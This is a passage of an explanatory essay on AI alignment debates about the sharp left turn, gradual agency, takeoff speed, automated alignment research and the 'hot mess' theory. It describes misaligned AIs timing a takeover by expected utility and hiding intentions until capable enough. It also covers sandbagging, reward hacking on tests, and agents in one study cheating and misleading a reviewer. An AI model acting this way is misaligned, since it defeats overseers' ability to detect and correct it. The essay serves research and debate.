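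Byrnes argues that a loop with three parts made this possible: people generate ideas, select the good ones, and build further ideas on those without limit. Pope's account of culture deals mainly with generating ideas, which language models already do well. Mathematicians locked in a building with pens and paper for a month will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense even when nobody checks them. For Byrnes, the left turn is the move from AI that can't run the whole loop by itself to AI that can, in any field. In early 2025, he thought that no publicly available model did so to any significant degree. OpenAI's mathematics papers are only partial evidence that this has changed, because for many of them a proof checker was available to select the good ideas.

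A commenter argued to Byrnes that if each model is only 10% more capable than the last, safety methods that work on one will probably work on the next. Byrnes replied that this measures a different kind of progress. Language models had been improving every few months because people kept improving them, whereas humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with no outside help and essentially the same brains. His reply shows that smooth progress when people improve a system doesn't guarantee smooth progress when the system advances on its own, but it gives no reason to expect a jump.

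Pope's objection therefore removes human evolution as evidence about timing. Soares's free parameter doesn't depend on evolution, since it is a claim about what training does and doesn't correct, and experiments on trained models can provide evidence about it. The objection also leaves Byrnes's loop intact, but he expects a much less sudden change than the phrase "sharp left turn" implies. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, lasting perhaps a couple of years. At the recent pace of releases, that is several generations of models, each of which researchers could test. He expects them to squander the time, but that is a forecast about their behavior rather than the speed of the transition.

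## The case that coherent agency grows by degrees

The left turn Byrnes describes would take a couple of years. Ngo described an even more gradual change in his 2021 discussions with Yudkowsky. He argued that a system can have different ingredients of agency to different degrees, and that the mix depends largely on what its training rewarded.

### Ingredients that come in amounts

Ngo called modelling the real world "a very continuous variable". Physics equations that are almost pure mathematics are at one end, and humans moving around in physical bodies are at the other. A system that only reads files of results from a particle collider would be much nearer the mathematics. He thought causal reach, meaning how much a system acts on the world to get a result, was also continuous. Good science requires some of it, but far less than running a company does. He also thought an AI might solve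 scientific problems while knowing very little about itself, even that it is an AI. Nearly every organism has some model of itself, but he doubted that an AI would develop one unless training pushed hard for it.

Ngo argues that a chief executive has to stay coherent over long periods, which takes memory, motivation and some awareness of her own thinking, while mathematics depends more on recognising patterns. If he is right, companies could build AI systems that are superb at mathematics well before ones that are passable managers. The uneven record of AI systems in mathematics and in running vending machines roughly fits this. But Yudkowsky also expected mathematics to come early, so the record does little to favour either man's view.

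Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered much less than the machinery needed to produce any at all. He argued that making one mRNA vaccine in the 16th century would have been nearly as hard as making a million, because the hard part is building an industry that can make the first one. Ngo agreed about the machinery, but said he was also relying on the premise that a system can have a little of the ability to reason about causing things. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said an AI that only analysed observations it had no part in producing would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science", but he couldn't think of anything it could do that would save the world. By then they were arguing less about whether partial agency can exist than about whether it would be useful.

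Ngo's example of a missing ingredient was a long attention span; an agent without one would forget what it is doing after a week or a month. Yudkowsky's reply about Transformer-XL suggests that a system's attention span can extend beyond what it was trained on, so agents may develop a long one anyway. But he also said that limiting the attention span, and raising the limit slowly, was among the obvious ways to reduce the danger. Ngo thought developers could get such a limit without imposing it, by training agents in settings where a long memory brings no benefit. Yudkowsky warned that information can get past the limit, because what the system still remembers may carry information about what it has forgotten.

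If Ngo is right that training instils what it rewards, agents will learn to remember and persist as companies train them to work for weeks. The tasks that AI systems can complete have been getting longer. His argument therefore implies that agency will arrive, but gradually.

In a write-up after the sessions, Ngo said most of his probability of catastrophe came from AIs trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in rich environments instead of on set tasks. He thought this was a long way off, since long real-world projects give feedback very slowly and good artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing that posing a hard problem usually takes less work than solving it. How long the gradual period lasts may depend more on how hard these environments are to build than on whether agency is continuous in principle.

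### Smooth progress and the first critical try

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He says he mostly states his views there without arguing for them. He expects each advance to add a little capability and to be widely used at several companies before the next one builds on it.

Christiano had earlier made this forecast precise by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so people would live through an extraordinary boom before the even faster one. In Yudkowsky's rival picture, growth stays at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. Economic growth doesn't directly measure AI systems' goals, and AI without goals that hold across situations could still produce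 a boom. But a boom would at least mean that very capable systems were in wide use, where people could study them.

Christiano gives a few reasons to expect gradual progress. Training rewards systems for doing impressive things, so it weeds out any that hide their abilities, and a system that can invent molecular machines will have had predecessors that did something slightly less impressive. He expects AI to improve itself by doing research much as humans do, getting gradually better at it, with no threshold at which it becomes "smart enough". Developers also keep training their systems as intelligence rises, so a method that worked on a weak system doesn't have to work on a much more capable one all at once.

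His version of gradual change can still be fast. He thinks AI could go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing a large majority of it within a few years, and that the shift from large impact to an unrecognisable world might take only months. He also thinks a catastrophe could well look like an abrupt coup.

Christiano's most useful disagreement is with how Yudkowsky talks about having only one chance at alignment. He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, when a failure would be fatal, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Similarly, a parachute has to open on a skydiver's first jump, but its makers can test it with sandbags for years beforehand. For alignment, he points to toy models of failure, standards for understanding networks that researchers can't yet meet, and open questions in theory. He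 thinks people can also study in advance how an AI might change its behaviour to deceive its makers.

He worries that nothing forces anyone to do this work. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they may push ahead without solving it. He says this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but doesn't make the scientific problem much harder.

Yudkowsky later clarified his position in a reply to a review of Christiano's list. He said that guessing the solution "even with some safe weak lesser tries is still impossibly hard". So he and Christiano both expect some practice attempts, but disagree about how much researchers can learn from them.

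### Doubts about the smooth path

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, wrote that review, and she sided more with Yudkowsky about the path of AI progress. Through her own theoretical work, she had identified several properties of human thinking that the best AI systems of the time seemed to lack. She expects each to require a qualitative advance, so she expects progress to come in spurts. For the same reason, she expects powerful AI later than either man does.

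She also had a more technical objection. Christiano had modelled AI progress with an equation in which capability, x, speeds up its own growth:

dx/dt = x²

The solution, x = 1/(T − t), rises smoothly and goes to infinity at time T. He also treated a new technology as a second smooth curve that starts below the old one and overtakes it, so that the level never jumps. Kosoy combined the two ideas. Suppose, for example, that the old approach follows x = 1/(10 − t), with t in years, and that a new approach, designed for self-improvement, follows x = 1/(4(5 − t)). The new one starts at half the level of the old and catches up after three years and four months. Capability then starts to grow four times as fast, though its level doesn't jump. The explosion is now 20 months away instead of six years and eight months.

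Kosoy says that her theoretical models favour an early arrival of strong self-improvement, but she doesn't set them out in the review. Her example therefore shows only that a curve without jumps can leave very little time, not that it will. One commenter made a similar forecast from a simpler argument. He expected AI to improve gradually until it can do research by itself, then to reach superintelligence within months, because machines can think so much faster than people.

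Kosoy thinks experiments teach much more when researchers have a solid theory for extrapolating from them, and that alignment has no such theory. She also questions whether training weeds out systems that hide their abilities. A system trained in a field with plenty of data could deliberately fail when put to work in a field with little, and no training would correct the failure.

### What smooth growth leaves untested

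Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes an argument that still applies if Christiano is right that progress will be gradual. Part of that argument is about thresholds. An online supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, returns to human evolution, where gradual brain growth still produced a huge gap in ability, and adds that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI lie.

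The book divides AI development into Before, when AI can't kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals, and After, when it could kill everyone if it tried, so it must never try. People's methods have to work After, even though people can only test them Before.

One analogy for this is making a co-worker, Bob, the dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town and watch whether he abuses the job. But the townspeople can still beat him up and take the job away, so you learn little from his good behaviour about what he would do with an army. Unlike an inanimate object, Bob has an interest in how the test turns out. Researchers could try to read an AI's internal states and simulate a real opportunity, but the counterargument is that this depends on a theory of how its mind works, which nobody could fully test until the opportunity was real.

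*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book treats a continuous process as binary. AI's skills pass human level at different times, so no single moment separates Before from After, and people will have more than one chance. In the discussion below the essay, a defender of this view extended the story of Bob. Many Bobs would start as interns, then manage teams, then perhaps run real towns and provinces. For the disaster to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else. The defender thought it more likely that people would get many chances and fail at all of them.

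Another commenter replied, "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." The expected-utility rule helps show why. Suppose a misaligned AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and carrying on with its work at 25. It should try only once its chance of success passes 25%. That chance might rise by one point a month, yet the AI would behave perfectly at 24% and attack at 26%. If it expected its makers to replace it soon, carrying on might be worth only 10, and it would try at anything above 10%. An attempt at such low odds would probably fail and warn people of the danger.

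The switch is this sharp only for an AI that applies the rule reliably. One that applied it erratically might try at 3%, get caught and be studied by researchers. So the less coherently a misaligned system optimizes, the more warning it gives. As coherence grows, these clumsy attempts should become rarer, and that decline would look just like success at alignment.

A commenter who broadly agreed that people could study such systems in advance described a case in which they couldn't. In this case, AIs above some capability level X can reliably hide their intentions, takeover becomes possible at a much higher level Y, and the AIs in between are willing to wait for one another. Researchers can then catch and study only the AIs below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. The AIs below X may also be unrepresentative, because they are bad at hiding. Smooth growth makes getting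 from X to Y take longer but doesn't close this gap.

The lessons may still transfer, since a new setting may not differ in the ways that matter. As one participant in the discussion said, most machines built in America work in Australia. But learning from experience in time requires smooth growth, because otherwise there are no intermediate systems to learn from. It also requires those systems to fail visibly, and the remedies to keep working once an AI could get away with resisting them. More time would still help. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* judged that a three-year period of nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely, though this was a personal estimate without a calculation behind it.

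### Whether weaker systems can help align stronger ones

Ngo hoped that AI would do much of the alignment research before it became dangerous. Christiano expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that alignment research is among the most dangerous jobs to give an AI, because it involves writing AI code and modelling human psychology in detail.

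Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. In a broader test in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults in small models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

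For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. Each round was a fresh session, so the agent kept what it had learned in a memory file. This file is close to the leak Yudkowsky described in 2021, except that the developers built it on purpose. It lets a system that can stay on task for only a limited time work for two days.

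The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If training raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, the method has closed 0.75 of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, and the mean falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one benchmark. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

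For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further test, they did better than the untrained models in almost all of the simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because each human had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct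 comparison.

In the experiment closest to Ngo's hope, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. It brought that version to an alignment score of 65%, which is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scores 72%. But the two models were only two points apart on an index of general capability (156 against 158), the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet was working to improve the same kind of audit score that the researchers then reported. The result is encouraging evidence about one small step between generations, but it is little evidence about a long series of such steps.

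The paper was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but a later version drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The addition matters more, because an agent can only improve a score that someone has already worked out how to measure. None of the ten faults is a lasting aim that a model carries from one context to another. Even power seeking here means that a 3-billion-parameter model takes advantages it doesn't need. Chen and colleagues expect harder faults to appear only when models work independently for days. Each experiment would then take far longer, and they worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability. Kosoy had similarly argued against Christiano that goals for AI research may be much easier to specify than goals for alignment research.

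Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, examine the plan of repeating such steps, with each generation of AI supplying evidence that the next isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that the plan could go badly wrong even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming. Much of the work consists of judgements that humans are bad at checking, such as what a good test score implies about behaviour outside the test. Training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice.

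They also worry about how the evidence adds up. Suppose five studies find a model safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but 1 in 10 if every error would come from the same mistaken assumption. AI systems that do research and share weights and training data are more likely to share assumptions, and people can't safely test for the mistake by deploying the model.

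*Can we safely automate alignment research?* is more hopeful about part of this. It proposes using automated researchers on experimental work first, including work on better ways to check AI research, but notes that scheming would change the analysis. In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. Opus 4.8, the same model the agents ran on, made the final decision on each suspected case, so the count leaves out any cheating it failed to recognise. The researchers add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

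## The case that greater capability does not bring coherence

Supporters of the sudden and gradual forecasts assume that capable AI systems will end up pursuing goals coherently, and differ only on the pace. Supporters of the third forecast think a system can get much better at its work without coming any closer to pursuing one consistent set of goals.

### Pseudo-agents

In her 2022 essay, Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for any machine that pushes towards particular goals without being a true utility maximizer. Nothing physical can maximize exactly, so every goal-directed thing, including people, is at best a pseudo-agent. She is more interested in weak pseudo-agents, which make some outcome much more likely while acting even less like maximizers than people do. They don't search for new ways to bring about the outcome or change themselves to pursue it more consistently.

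She imagines a housekeeping robot that runs on an enormous number of reflexes. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. With enough of these rules, it could tidy a house reliably. But it wouldn't discover a strange new way to tidy, and there is no reason to expect it to cope with a house that its rules didn't cover. It also wouldn't become more coherent over time unless some of its reflexes happened to make it think about improving itself.

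Grace thinks the market may favour machines like this over maximizers. People want goal-directed machines so they can give a machine an objective and leave the planning to it. But if a near-maximizer does serious damage whenever someone states its objective slightly wrong, buyers have a reason to choose something much less goal-directed. She compares this with hiring, where employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in ways nobody foresaw. She admits that the market would probably still produce more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the buyer.

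Grace also doubts that an incoherent system would reliably repair itself. Suppose it prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers oranges to the level of pears. It still prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences remain circular. Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

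Her essay makes it plausible that useful machines can have little coherence, and it offers a reason for companies to build them. She doesn't measure the pressures toward more coherence. She says their strength is an empirical question, as is how much goal pursuit it would take to cause a disaster.

### The hot mess theory and its survey

In 2023, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed the hot mess theory, which holds that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of any single goal. His main example is humans, who are apparently the most intelligent species on Earth but often undermine their own plans.

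He tested the idea by surveying 14 friends who had backgrounds in neuroscience and machine learning. According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and human institutions. Five people, including one of the four, ranked all 60 by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Hägele and colleagues add that the raters didn't know the hypothesis, each saw the list in a random order, and nobody ranked the list by both qualities.

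Things that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent by the other group. The correlation was strong for living creatures and machine learning models, and moderate for institutions. The raters mostly agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence differed greatly.

The wording of the question may partly explain the raters' answers, because it described coherence in three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how far the entity is "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the theory, argued that this wording mixes up two properties. Mentioning a single utility function makes people think of simple, specific goals, so a thermostat seems more coherent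 than Google. Self-undermining behaviour is internal conflict, as when someone keeps making and abandoning the same resolution. A company with many complicated goals but little conflict between them would rate low on simplicity and high on harmony, so a rater would have to decide which mattered more.

If raters mostly judged simplicity, the survey shows only that cleverer entities have more goals and act in more ways, as one would expect. For institutions, the selection of entries might also explain the result. If organisations become famous by being either clever or well coordinated, a list of famous organisations will contain few that are neither, and the two qualities will look opposed on the list even if they are unrelated among organisations in general.

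Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and acknowledged that less coherent things might still be more effective. He suggested that a system's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If total capability rises tenfold while that fraction falls from 80% to 20%, the system is still two and a half times as effective as before. So smarter systems won't necessarily get less done, even if the hot mess theory is correct.

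### A measure of how failures vary

Sohl-Dickstein wanted objective measurements to replace the raters' opinions, and *The Hot Mess of AI*, which he wrote with Hägele and colleagues, supplies one for a narrower property, error-incoherence. Statisticians call the constant part of an error bias and the changing part variance, so the score is:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. Each answer can be written as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). If a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, its average answer is (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). The bias² is the squared distance from this average to the correct answer, 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The variance is the average squared distance from the model's individual answers to its own average. That squared distance is 0.18 for each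 A and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 for each B, so the variance is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. The error-incoherence is the variance divided by the sum of bias² and variance, 0.42 / (0.18 + 0.42) = 0.7.

The same arithmetic gives these scores for four patterns of answers:

| Answers over many attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four options equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
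| A 70%, the others 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.7 |

The model in the last row gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs, yet it scores higher than a model that guesses at random. The score compares all of a model's answers, including the correct ones, so it also changes with accuracy. For a model whose only wrong answer is B, the score under squared error equals the proportion of answers that are right. If that model improves from 30% correct to 60%, its error-incoherence doubles, even though its wrong answers are all still B.

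The paper uses three loss functions. One is squared error, called the Brier score for multiple-choice answers, but the main multiple-choice results use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. KL can give very different scores. With single-letter answers and the tiny constant that the researchers add to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, random guessing scores about 0.93 under KL instead of 0.5, and a model that is right 70% of the time scores almost exactly 1. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with both measures, and the trends are more informative than the levels. They didn't compute a score for the third loss, which counts each answer as right or wrong, because its bias and variance don't add up properly across a set of questions.

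The score for a whole test is the total variance over all the questions divided by the total error. Questions that a model always gets right therefore add nothing, and the ones with the largest errors count most.

### What the experiments found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. All three write out their reasoning before they answer, and all were frontier models during the study in summer 2025. The team used Qwen3 to study the effect of size and repeated that part with the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

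The multiple-choice tests were GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and MMLU, which covers general knowledge. On SWE-bench Verified, the models worked as agents to fix 500 real software problems, and the error was the squared difference between the unit test results and a perfect pass. A fourth set of questions covered attitudes that matter for safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its training objective.

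Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the team put ten different sets of examples before each question and took three answers with each set, so the variance includes sensitivity to the examples as well as chance. When they took 100 answers per question from o3-mini, the averages over the whole test settled after about 30 answers per question, but the scores for individual questions may not have.

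Their most robust finding is that errors vary more when models reason for longer or take more actions. They sorted the questions by average reasoning length, divided them into equal groups and computed an error-incoherence score for each group. The score rose with length for every frontier model and task they measured. On SWE-bench it rose fastest for o3-mini, which started lowest, and more slowly for o4-mini, which started higher. Among Qwen3 models, length predicted the score better than size did, and models of every size had almost the same score at a given length, even though the larger ones got more answers right.

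Models also reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers tried to separate length from difficulty. For each GPQA question, they split a model's answers into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate as the others but had much higher error-incoherence. The researchers found a similar result when they split the attempts at each software problem by number of actions.

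OpenAI and Anthropic let customers make a model think for longer by setting a larger reasoning budget. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to correct itself, but the companies don't publish how the budgets work. The researchers also searched Qwen3's reasoning for the word "Wait" as a sign of self-correction. They found no clear pattern on GPQA, but on MMLU error-incoherence rose with the frequency of the word.

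Combining several attempts worked much better. The team took 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32, a technique called ensembling. In theory, averaging E independent attempts divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, and the results matched this. For the model in the table that answers A 70% of the time and spreads the rest evenly, averaging four attempts would reduce the variance from 0.48 to 0.12. Its error-incoherence would fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and its total error from 0.60 to 0.24. Averaging is easy with exam answers but often impossible for an agent, because actions such as sending a payment can't be repeated and averaged.

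Scale has mixed effects on incoherence. A heading in the revised paper reads "Larger and more intelligent systems are sometimes more incoherent", and the abstract describes the relationship as "experiment dependent". In Qwen3, bias shrank with size at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, while variance shrank quickly on the easy ones and slowly on the hard ones, so error-incoherence fell with size on the easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest. It also trended upwards on the hardest MMLU questions in Gemma 3, but not in Llama 3. Part of any such rise may occur because error-incoherence changes with accuracy, and larger models get more of the hard questions right. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because it also rose on the easy questions, where error-incoherence fell.

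On the safety questions, error-incoherence again rose with the length of the reasoning, though some of these results are noisy. Sonnet 4's changing answers about being disconnected are an extreme case, which the team chose because it had one of the highest variances in the data. The team also asked the questions without answer options and measured how much the meaning of the replies varied. This variation also tended to grow with longer reasoning, but the team could not measure bias without a correct answer.

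### Networks that have to learn to optimize

Hägele and colleagues didn't investigate what causes these trends, but they offer a reason to expect them. A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines what it does next, such as a pendulum or the weather. A language model is one too, because each word it writes becomes part of the text that determines the next word. Most dynamical systems don't steer towards anything, and they write that the ones which optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all possible systems, which means roughly that you would never get one by picking at random. A language model therefore has to learn to act as an optimizer, just as it has to learn to do what people intend, and the researchers see no reason why optimizing should be easier to learn. As a model gains abilities, it also has more possible states and actions to keep under control.

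They add that small deviations accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects them, so a system drifts further from its goal with each step and ends up somewhere different on each attempt.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* answers this with a passage that its author had Claude Opus 4.5 write. According to the passage, systems that produce grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet language models do both. Companies train networks deliberately rather than picking them at random, and they spend a great deal of money on making them pursue long tasks to the end. The researchers replied that this was their point, since every interesting property takes hard work to instil. That reply is fair, but it weakens the argument a lot, because if optimizing is as hard to instil as grammar was, we should expect companies to manage it.

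One experiment was meant to test what a network learns first. It trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for a function's lowest point. The function had four variables and was shaped like a bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. The program moved downhill from 20,000 random starting points, taking 4,096 steps of fixed length from each. Networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters then learned to predict the program's next step, digit by digit. In the test, each network had to take 2,048 steps by itself from thousands of starting points, starting each step where the last one ended.

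Because bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew, the researchers conclude that the larger networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. But the networks always chose their most likely next digit, so a given starting point always led to the same result. The variance in this experiment must therefore come from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts at one task.

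Another objection in the critique is that the small networks were biased because they were weak. None of them had a different goal, so their improvement is little evidence about whether a capable system would acquire the right one. A defender of the paper thought the improvement was still some evidence that networks learn the right target first, but wasn't sure how much.

The result is also less comforting than it sounds because the larger networks, whose errors had the higher error-incoherence, were the better optimizers. They followed the correct path for longer, and in the paper's illustration the largest network follows it almost perfectly. Their higher error-incoherence describes only the small amount of error that remained.

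### Objections, concessions and revisions

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects mainly to the paper's use of the word "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled and doesn't get much done, but the paper uses the word to describe the make-up of an agent's errors, however few there are. The critique gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is almost 1, but it hardly ever makes a mistake, and the score doesn't rule out that it is pursuing goals of its own. A commenter added that the best strategy is often random. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move a third of the time, and a measure that treats variation as error would count this as a fault.

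One of the researchers conceded much of this in a reply below the critique. The researcher said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and that the team hadn't studied other relevant kinds of coherence, such as how few errors a model makes or whether the errors within one transcript resemble each other. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Another reply contained an apology for the accompanying blog post, which the team had put together much more hastily than the paper.

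The researchers then revised both the paper and the blog post. The abstract now says that "error-incoherence", rather than "incoherence", changes with scale. The blog post had claimed that scale "doesn't imply supercoherence", meaning the single-minded pursuit of one goal. It now says that scale doesn't imply "errors will be more coherent", and it has a new section on the method's limits. But the revision is incomplete, because the paper keeps a sentence from its ICLR conference abstract that predicts a future of industrial accidents in which AIs are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

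The two sides still disagree about scale. By the critique's count, error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the experiments, and in Gemma 3 it fell on four of the five groups of questions. The researchers answered that intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of their three settings, meaning the small networks and Sohl-Dickstein's survey. The survey measured opinions about something else, so I would not count it. The results from language models show that scale alone doesn't reliably reduce error-incoherence, as the revised blog post claims, but they don't show that scale generally increases it.

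The finding about length is stronger, but it may reflect the questions more than the models. Another critic suggested that on many questions a short chain of plausible reasoning can reach only one or two of the options, while a long chain can reach nearly all of them. Anyone's answers to such a question would vary more after long reasoning, so splitting the answers at the median doesn't isolate anything about the model. The experiment with reasoning budgets supports this doubt, because when the researchers made the models think for longer, the errors became slightly more consistent if they changed at all. Long reasoning may often be a sign that a model has already made a mistake. The distinction matters less for forecasting, because if long tasks simply offer more ways to go wrong, future systems' failures on them will still vary.

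*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a test to help identify why an agent fails. The agent might lose track of an instruction from thousands of words earlier, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation fully and choose badly because of a flaw in its values. The test repeats the failed attempts with the forgotten instruction restored just before the decision, and then with a prompt to ask for more information. Any failures that remain are probably problems of values. The author expects forgetting to explain most of the rise in incoherence with length, but hasn't run the test.

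How much this implies about superintelligence depends partly on what a dangerous system would look like in these tests. According to the critique, the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. The researchers replied that a schemer fits their framework easily, since it would consistently produce an outcome people don't want, and this would show up as bias. That is true if the schemer acts on its aims during the tests, but one that behaved well while people were measuring it would show only its ordinary mistakes, which could be as variable as any other system's.

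The paper's defender in the comments made a better case for its relevance. If Soares is right, training produces a powerful general ability to achieve things while leaving the goal loosely determined. A system with that ability should fail in consistent ways, because it could pursue its goal effectively and would vary its behavior only when that helped. We'd expect inconsistent failures if no such ability had formed. The results therefore count against the sharp left turn, but the defender called them "extremely weak evidence", which seems right because nobody suspects these models of having reached that stage.

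The researchers put more trust in extrapolation. One of them pointed out that progress in AI has rested on scaling laws, smooth trends in prediction error that held from toy systems up to very capable ones. This researcher expects trends in the types of error to predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. But so far these trends are less regular than the ones for prediction error, which makes the argument less persuasive. On the hardest questions the trend is noisy, and it goes in the opposite direction in one of three model families.

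Hägele and colleagues also describe a case in which the trend should reverse. They divide bias into two parts: the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people meant by it. They don't think the second gap was meaningful in their own experiments, which mostly had clear right answers, but it can be elsewhere. If a company wants working software but rewards programs for passing a set of tests, a model might learn to cheat on them. As models become more capable, the variance and the gap between behaviour and objective should both shrink towards zero, but the gap between the objective and what people meant should not. The researchers worry that this remaining gap would then dominate the error, so the most capable models would fail in the same way every time.

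## Whether success at long tasks requires pursuing goals

Hägele and colleagues argue that small deviations accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. A system that reliably finishes long tasks must therefore keep correcting these deviations. Soares argued in 2023 that any system that does this already wants something, in a weak sense of the word. If he is right, any AI that companies build to work alone for weeks will also pursue goals.

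### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares argued that AI's weakness at long projects, such as large and novel engineering work, and its apparent lack of wants were "more-or-less the same fact". He was replying to people who said language models had turned out not to want much and who asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds.

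In his behaviourist sense, an AI wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out its oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Real projects go wrong in ways nobody predicted. An agent that switched to a new target each time something went wrong would rarely reach its original one, so Soares concludes that an agent that does reach its original target probably keeps returning to it. He treats this tendency as a matter of degree.

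Soares had argued in an earlier comment that a system can't avoid this by writing a complete plan at the start and leaving people to carry it out, because the plan would be too big to write. Suppose a research project has ten experiments in a row, each with three possible results. The plan needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 branches, and the system has to work out what the results would mean in every branch, though only one will happen. Consulting the system again after each experiment takes much less work, but then the system is steering the project.

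Soares also repeats his earlier claim that training doesn't settle which target an AI pursues, though he admits he offers even less argument for it. He expects the AI to pursue a tangle of aims that happened to be correlated with the intended one during training.

He opened the essay by apologising for its vagueness and calling its point almost tautological. A later reviewer thought the main point obvious but useful. Investors complain that AI doesn't pursue long-term goals by itself, and the same fact relieves people worried about safety. Companies are trying to change this, so the relief may not last.

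### Whose goal it is

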